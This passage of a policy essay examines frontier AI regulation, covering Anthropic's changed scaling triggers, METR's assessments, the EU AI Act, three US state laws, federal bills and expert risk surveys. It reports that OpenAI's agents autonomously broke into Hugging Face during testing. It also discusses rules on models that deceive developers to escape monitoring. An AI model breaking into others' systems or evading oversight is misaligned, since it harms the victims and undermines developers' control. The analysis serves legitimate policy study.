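Their reason for agreeing should worry a regulator more than the agreement reassures it. If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve, and the report may not show the change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a company reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also reports "low" 60% of the time when the risk is high, then a report of "low" reduces the chance of high risk only to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.855), or about 7%. If the company missed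 a high risk just 10% of the time, the same report would reduce the chance to about 1%. Regulators therefore need to know how often a company misses a high risk before they use a rule that treats "low" as a reason to do nothing.

METR had far better access in its next project. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's researchers analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep out details that could help its competitors. That is a fair commercial reason, but the redactions leave the public with few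 means of checking METR's conclusions. A law along the lines of Casper and colleagues' goals would at least give a regulator the full evidence.

It would also make access to AI companies' data and models a right. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from these companies, but it relies on them for data and free use of their models, and they can stop providing both.

### How Anthropic changed its triggers

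Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, still reflected in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was weaker than many people believed, even before the company dropped it. According to GovAI, a footnote had always allowed exceptions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

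The third version, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons but moved protection against theft of its models by states to the list of recommendations for the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and weaken them if competitors lagged behind. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

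The threshold for automated research also rose in the third version. Previously, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The third version dropped that threshold and kept only one for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Passing it no longer committed Anthropic to making the case, although the company recommends that every developer do so.

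In return, Anthropic introduced the risk reports and a public list of safety goals. GovAI was at first rather negative about the new version but came to see it more favourably, because it thought Anthropic would probably never have paused anyway and that an honest policy was better than one the company would not follow. The old design also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had passed a threshold, since admitting it would have had such serious consequences for the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, is harsher, calling the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Both judgements can be right, and together they suggest that a company will keep a voluntary trigger only while the safeguard behind it is not too burdensome. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it did in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model, but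 it makes that choice case by case.

Some smaller changes came at convenient moments. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic decided that its next level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, and it put that level into effect for the first time the same month. The company explained that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the dangers in question. That may be true, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it had learned something or because it would soon have to meet it.

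### Who decides that a trigger has been met

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. A model that passes the automated-research threshold needs an outside review if its public risk report has significant redactions, but the company decides whether the model has passed the threshold. Since April 2026, an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had the power to request a review and to approve or reject the reviewers.

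The automated-research threshold shows how much room for judgment these decisions leave. A model passes it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also passes if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If models normally became 9 times better in a year, by some measure of effective scale, they would have to become 81 times better (9 × 9).

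On 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, Anthropic changed the definition again. Under the new definition, a model would not pass the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. The company reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

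METR's separate estimate for October was even closer to the threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the pace of progress was about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. The July change would not help Anthropic here, because the estimate is for the overall pace.

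Governments also change the triggers for regulation. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Casper and colleagues warned that this might permanently stall a proposed rule on reporting models and computing power. Officials can also quietly raise a threshold to help a favored domestic company, and outsiders can't check for this while the US government keeps its framework for frontier models unpublished.

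Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A statute could give this job to an independent body, require public reasons for any change to a trigger, and apply a looser trigger only to models that a company had not yet begun to train. If a developer failed to hand over its test results, the law could treat the trigger as met.

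Independent measurements would be no clearer, since METR's own staff disagreed about how fast Anthropic was accelerating. Legislators therefore have to decide in advance what happens when an estimate's range includes the legal threshold. With a threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.3 to 3, the new duties would apply at once if the developer had to prove it was below the threshold, but would not yet apply if the regulator had to prove the developer had crossed it.

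## Which long-term risks current laws reach

By December 2026, AI law no longer dealt only with short-term harms. The European Union and California had rules in force on mass-casualty risks from the most capable models, and New York and Illinois had passed similar ones. But these rules mainly cover sudden, extreme harms. Legislators have done much less about harm that builds up slowly, most of which falls outside the American statutes' definitions of catastrophe.

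### The two parts of the EU AI Act

One part of the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. It treats others as high-risk and requires the companies behind them to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. The high-risk fields include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies that offer chatbots or publish deepfakes mostly only have to disclose that AI is involved, and most other uses carry no new duties. This part of the Act resembles case-by-case regulation because its rules depend on the use, but its duties apply before anyone is hurt.

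The other part covers general-purpose models however they are used, which fills one of the gaps Kolt found in the early drafts. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce large-scale dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 12 days to do that many. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. This power partly answers Wang and colleagues' objection that computation is a poor guide to danger.

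The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm stems from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. A Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. When enforcement began, the Commission named the same four and added threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

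Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the binding duties behind it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters for catastrophic risks. Meta has not signed any of the code.

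### Delays for hiring tools but not for large models

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act for the first time, with a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. The regulation postponed most of the high-risk rules but kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

| Rule | Date it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
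| Disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply to a recruiter's screening software until the end of 2027, but the Commission can already fine the developer of a model that might help someone build a weapon. This is almost the opposite of what critics of short-term regulation would expect. Job applicants still have some protection in the meantime, because the recruiter has to obey older EU laws on discrimination and data protection.

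The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model and order the provider to fix problems. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that it can have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus put the office in sole charge of certain products built on general-purpose models, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these products and services, it can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a violation continues.

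It has some help finding violations. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) mentions a panel of 60 independent experts, a whistleblower tool, and a channel through which companies can report the provider of a model they build on. National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact for market surveillance. This delay matters more for high-risk products, which national authorities mostly supervise, than for the largest models.

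OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shortly before the new powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The case also exposes a possible gap in the Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were still in testing, so the company could argue that the Act did not apply. The Commission could reply that developers must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, but nobody has yet tested either argument in court.

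### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. The table draws on AGORA's full-text copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the amending bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
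|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same | Same |
| Documents to publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same |
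| Time limit for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration and whistleblower protection, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

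Besides setting a number of casualties, the definition requires the model to be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could do all three and still fall below the states' threshold, although the EU would cover it. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of covered models and developers every year, starting by January 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

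These laws go further than the EU Act in expressly covering a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months.

These laws leave the most important decisions to the developer. Each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses its own safeguards, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. But a company can drop a promise from its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a law like this would not have stopped Anthropic from giving up its promise to pause.

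The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, then signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the original text before it took effect and replaced it with one close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. None of the three states can now block a release under these laws merely because a model is too dangerous.

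In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for AEI, John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Rinehart, also at AEI, would rather rely on existing law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues take a view similar to Bailey's in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. In their account, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives officials means to check what the companies claim. They also think California will need better independent testing and fuller reports of serious incidents.

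The break-in at Hugging Face shows why fuller reports would help. In all three states, a "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

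Nobody reported that the break-in had killed or injured anyone, or done $1 billion in damage. Only the last category might apply, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report an autonomous cyberattack by its own agents on another company. This seems to be a serious flaw in laws meant to gather evidence.

The state penalties are also small. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. State penalties can add up across many violations, and a company may care more about the embarrassment than the money. Still, the fine alone would not deter a developer that expected to gain a month's lead by skipping part of its own framework.

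Illinois adds an audit. Auditors can see unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid according to their findings. They check whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own framework, so they could accurately approve a company that fully followed a weak framework.

Victims keep their existing rights. Illinois gives them no new right to sue under the Act, but in both Illinois and California the new duties add to those under other laws. This avoids a problem Kaminski found with medical devices, where federal regulation displaced patients' lawsuits.

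### Bills in Congress

Congress could override these state laws with federal law, which is called preemption. As of late November 2026, it had not passed any of the main proposals for mandatory rules on frontier models, according to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Tam describes bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release, and ways to suspend or shut down a dangerous system. Federal policy has relied instead on voluntary measures. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

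The draft Great American AI Act has the most developed oversight system. LawAI, a legal think tank, explains that the draft would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body now within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and make it independent of the institute. The center would oversee reporting duties like those in California and New York and run a system in which independent companies regularly audit developers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts these compulsory outside assessments with the EU's product rules, under which manufacturers declare their own compliance. That contrast fits high-risk products better than general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Office can evaluate directly.

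Accounts conflict on how the draft would affect state law. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override a group of state laws, including California's safety disclosure law and Illinois's SB 315, while Roll Call has described a three-year preemption. Supporters and opponents may therefore be arguing about different provisions or different versions.

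In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) calls it the strongest and most comprehensive federal proposal so far, but predicts that it won't entirely please either safety advocates or large companies. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, a Washington State Democrat, has a separate framework. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

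That complaint is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier models. The three state laws differ so little that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a de facto national standard. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and undergoes an annual audit can meet most of the requirements that differ. California and New York can also let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal law. Illinois has a broader provision, which requires the federal law to include equivalent audits.

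Federal preemption could still remove protection. If Congress required published frameworks and incident reports but not audits, and displaced all state laws on the subject, Illinois's audit requirement would end before the first audit took place. A federal minimum that let states go further would preserve the audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Even so, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts show more states moving towards published safety frameworks.

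### Leaving AI to sector regulators

The United Kingdom chose to rely mainly on its existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. The government asked regulators to apply these principles in their own fields, but did not at first give them a new legal duty to do so. For example, a medical regulator would interpret safety for diagnostic software, and a financial regulator would interpret fairness for loans. The government also created what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models. Developers give it access voluntarily. In July 2024 a new government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill.

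This arrangement lets people who know each field make the decisions, and they can begin without waiting for Parliament. Protection against catastrophic risks depends on developers' goodwill, because the institute can find a dangerous ability but has no power to stop a release. No regulator is responsible for the total harm from a model used in many fields.

Sector rules can nonetheless do things that rules for developers can't. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone. A hospital needs secure computers whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all. But a hospital regulator can't inspect how a developer trains its models, so Howell's argument is a reason to have both kinds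 of rule.

### What federal documents cover

Counting documents gives an idea of where official attention goes, though it is a cruder test than reading statutes. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, analysed 684 US federal documents dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. The documents came from a collection of more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents in AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document on 24 types of risk and 14 sectors. A document got 1 if it did not mention a risk, 2 if it gave the risk no more than a few sentences, and 3 if it described specific measures against it.

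| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals of its own | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
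| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Interactions among AI agents | 9 | 1 |

More documents mention weapons and mass harm than discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that policymakers notice only immediate harms to individuals. (An appendix to the study swaps the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories, so the correct figure for weapons may be 160, which is even higher.) The neglected risks are mostly slow or spread out. Hung and colleagues found thin coverage of harms that were complex, indirect or cumulative, or for which nobody was clearly responsible.

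The study also compared the attention each sector received with how vulnerable experts thought it was. It converted the experts' vulnerability ratings from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on a given risk that mentioned the sector. Experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, a score of 1, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mentioned finance, so the gap was 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

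To get one figure for each sector, the study squared its 24 gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root. This gives large gaps extra weight. For example, gaps of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a score of about 0.64, while two gaps of 0.5 would give 0.5, even though both pairs average 0.5. Finance had the largest gap. Health care also ranked high once the study accounted for how detailed the documents were.

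AGORA leaves out most general laws, so the figures omit most banking and medical regulation and do not show that finance is unregulated. A document on fraud also need not mention every vulnerable sector, and Hung and colleagues treat the scores as a ranking rather than a measure of how much law is missing. The counts include bills that never passed and give a minor guideline the same weight as a major executive order. The underlying project compared the language model's scores with human scores on only six documents. The study excludes state laws such as SB 53 and everything after 20 January 2026.

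### What the experts feared

The vulnerability ratings came from a survey of 272 experts by the same research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its collaborators. The survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. It had three rounds in late 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026.

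The experts estimated how likely each of the 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, they put the probability at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. Dangerous capabilities came out at 21.5%. If people took practical measures to reduce the risks, five still had a probability above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
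- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power

Federal documents and state laws give the first two of these five far more attention than the other three. More than 100 federal documents mention each of the first two, while at most 38 mention any one of the others. The state definition of catastrophic risk covers many of the dangers in the first two and almost nothing in the other three. If the experts are right, legislators have concentrated on only the more dramatic part of the problem.

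The survey's numbers are open to doubt, however, because it counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. If AI cost two million workers $10,000 a year each for five years, the loss would reach $100 billion. That would be a serious loss for those workers, but few people would compare it to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match.

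The estimates are also hard to combine. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were all descriptions of the same few events, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities. The categories do overlap, since an AI system that helped design a biological weapon would fit at least two of them. People who volunteer to rate 24 AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues. The survey is better evidence of which risks experts consider comparable than of how likely any of them is.

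The experts thought users and the general public were most vulnerable, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing harm. This finding doesn't depend on exact probabilities, and it matches Kolt's explanation of why companies spend too little on safety.

### Twenty incidents of $60 million

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk requires the deaths or damage to come from "a single incident involving a frontier model". Suppose a model carries out 20 separate cyberattacks over a year without human supervision, and each causes $60 million in property damage. The total of $1.2 billion is above the $1 billion threshold, but each attack is far below it.

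| Harm worth $1.2 billion | Catastrophic under the state laws? | Other legal remedies |
|---|---|---|
| One unsupervised cyberattack damages property | Yes | Lawsuits by the victims |
| Twenty unrelated attacks do $60 million of damage each | Probably not | Lawsuits by the victims |
| One attack lowers share prices but damages nothing else | No, because the laws exclude losses in the value of equity | Possibly lawsuits by shareholders |
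| Chatbots steer 20 million people into paying $60 too much | No, because this isn't one of the three listed kinds of conduct | Class actions or a state attorney general |

The answer for the 20 attacks is only "probably not" because none of the statutes defines an incident. If all the attacks used the same stolen password, a state could argue that they were one incident with many victims, while the developer would have good reason to count them separately. Insurers fought over a similar question after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed that two aircraft meant two "occurrences" under its insurance, and juries reached different answers depending on the wording that applied to each insurer.

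A court would probably apply the single-incident rule to deaths as well as property damage, though the wording is ambiguous. "Arising from a single incident" comes straight after the words about property, so it could be read as applying only to property damage, in which case 51 deaths in 51 separate events would count. But the list of three kinds of conduct is attached to the same phrase, and it would make little sense for legislators to limit what the model must be doing when it destroys property but not when it kills people.

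Existing law can deal with the 20 attacks fairly well, even if the new statutes can't, because a company that has lost $60 million has good reason to sue and can afford to. The last case in the table is harder. The total loss is the same, but each person loses $60, so few would notice and none would hire a lawyer. A class action or a state attorney general could help if a company had misled them, but not if each recommendation was lawful and only slightly worse than it should have been.

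Legislators could drop the single-incident rule and add up a model's harm over a year. That would cover the 20 attacks but cause problems for popular products. If a billion people used a model and one in ten million died each year partly because of its mistakes, it would contribute to 100 deaths a year, twice the threshold, though it might save far more people. Without the single-incident rule and the list of conduct, nearly every successful model would count as a catastrophic risk, and the label would no longer identify the models that could help cause an epidemic. Both limits are therefore reasonable in a law about disasters.

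### Harm without an incident

Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe begins with harms people can recognise, such as manipulation and cyberattacks. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a process that could happen without anything going visibly wrong. It argues that large institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. If AI systems can fill these roles better and more cheaply, each institution has less reason to respond to what people want.

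The process could reinforce itself. A company that replaces its staff with AI becomes richer, while its former staff have less money with which to influence what companies produce. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may listen to them more than to voters. AI systems could also write much of what people read about these changes, which would make it harder to organise against the changes. This could all happen without anyone intending it, even if every model behaves exactly as its developer wished.

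For this reason, lawyers would have trouble finding a violation. A firm generally breaks no law by automating a clerk's job, even when other firms do the same. There is no incident to report, no property damage, and no model that has evaded control. The state laws also exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so they would not cover an administration that legally used AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation it once needed.

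One weakness of the theory is that institutions serve people for reasons other than needing their labour. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and remains a responsive democracy, though many other oil-rich states are not, and Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. Another weakness is that voters keep their legal power after they lose their economic power, and could use it to tax AI companies or share out ownership of them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this power may weaken before most people see a reason to use it. Nobody can yet settle the question from evidence, because the process, if it is real, has barely started.

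The EU Act comes closest to covering it. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole and does not require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. If a widely used model were gradually manipulating its users' political opinions, the AI Office could demand the provider's evidence and order changes without waiting for a disaster. The Office would find it harder to act on lost jobs or declining political influence, because the harm has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and each provider has to assess its own model. If ten companies each supplied a tenth of the AI replacing human workers, each could correctly report that withdrawing its model would change very little.

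## Whether law must lag behind AI

AI law has arrived late, but legislators chose much of the delay. The claim that law inevitably lags behind technology predates chatbots. In 2011, Gary Marchant, the law professor who recommends soft law, argued that new technologies were developing ever faster while the bodies that might oversee them were, if anything, slowing down. He argued that legislatures often deadlocked, agencies struggled to revise their rules, and courts took years to decide cases, so some problems fell under obsolete rules and others had no meaningful oversight.

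In a half-serious example of Marchant's, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it from starting because they feared it would destroy the Earth. The court refused to order a delay, and a spokesperson said a full decision could take several years. If the opponents had been right, the full decision would have come too late to matter. But the court ruled promptly on the delay, the only decision that could have made a difference, so a slow institution can act quickly on an urgent question if it already has the power to do so.

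### Three kinds of delay

Law can lag behind AI because officials are slow to notice a problem, legislators are slow to pass a rule, or the rule is slow to take effect. Fixing one of these delays may not fix the others. For example, the EU reportedly learned from a blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and passing laws faster would not have helped it find out sooner.

New York's RAISE Act shows the other two delays. The legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor spent nine months negotiating and signing changes, and companies then had another nine months before it applied. In Illinois, the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but its audits start about 18 months later, in January 2028. Some of that time is useful because auditors have to find people who understand frontier models, but legislators chose the start date.

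### How far AI can move in 18 months

METR's "time horizon" gives a rough idea of how much AI changes during such delays. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as a way to express a model's abilities in human terms. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

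P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the model succeeds half the time. If *b* were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would complete 89% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, and that the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

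In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) during a delay of *m* months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | 27 hours would become |
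|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year between reviews of a rule | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times | 7 weeks of full-time work |
| From signature to the first audits in Illinois | 18 | 5 | 32 times | 5 months |
| A law that expires after three years | 36 | 10 | About 1,000 times | 14 years |
| Four years between reviews | 48 | 13.3 | About 10,000 times | 140 years |

The last two rows are not believable as forecasts. Nobody could check them, because METR can't pay someone to spend 14 years on a test. But they do show how quickly a rule could go out of date if it depended on what models can do today. A list of biology questions that separates safe models from dangerous ones now might no longer do so by the first Illinois audit. A duty to report serious incidents would go out of date much more slowly, since it doesn't mention any particular ability.

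### What the time horizon leaves out

The horizon does not measure risk, because whether a model causes a disaster depends on who can use it, what safeguards it has, how well possible targets defend themselves, and whether it is good at the harmful task in question. A model that gets 32 times better at software by this measure might be no more useful to someone trying to grow a virus in a laboratory, or it might be far more than 32 times as dangerous if a small improvement in biology removed the last obstacle to making a weapon.

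A tenfold increase in task length does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 10% error in the doubling time, the thousandfold growth over three years could still be anywhere from about 550-fold to 2,200-fold. Estimates for single models are less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure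 AI performance*, reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model.

Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models intensively on such tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics and warned that the faster pace might not extend to other work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

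Real work inside AI companies looks harder for AI than the benchmark tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes. Predictions based on METR's trend give a task length 33 times longer. Naam also finds that the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

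OpenAI's results on longer tasks are less comforting. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Even doubling every seven months would mean sixfold growth in 18 months and 35-fold growth in three years, so Naam's criticism weakens the pacing argument but does not defeat it.

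The trend could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks some evidence "naively implies" that AI will far surpass people within a year. Cotra also wants much more and much better evidence, but for now legislators will have to work without it.

### A law overtaken while legislators wrote it

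The EU AI Act is the best evidence for Marchant's argument. Its first draft did not mention general-purpose models, but the final version has a chapter on them.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, which sorts AI systems by intended use |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council of member states, drafts an article under which general-purpose systems do not fall under the Act merely by being on sale |
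| May 2022 | France, the next chair, proposes duties for general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts a position that leaves the details of those duties to a later measure |
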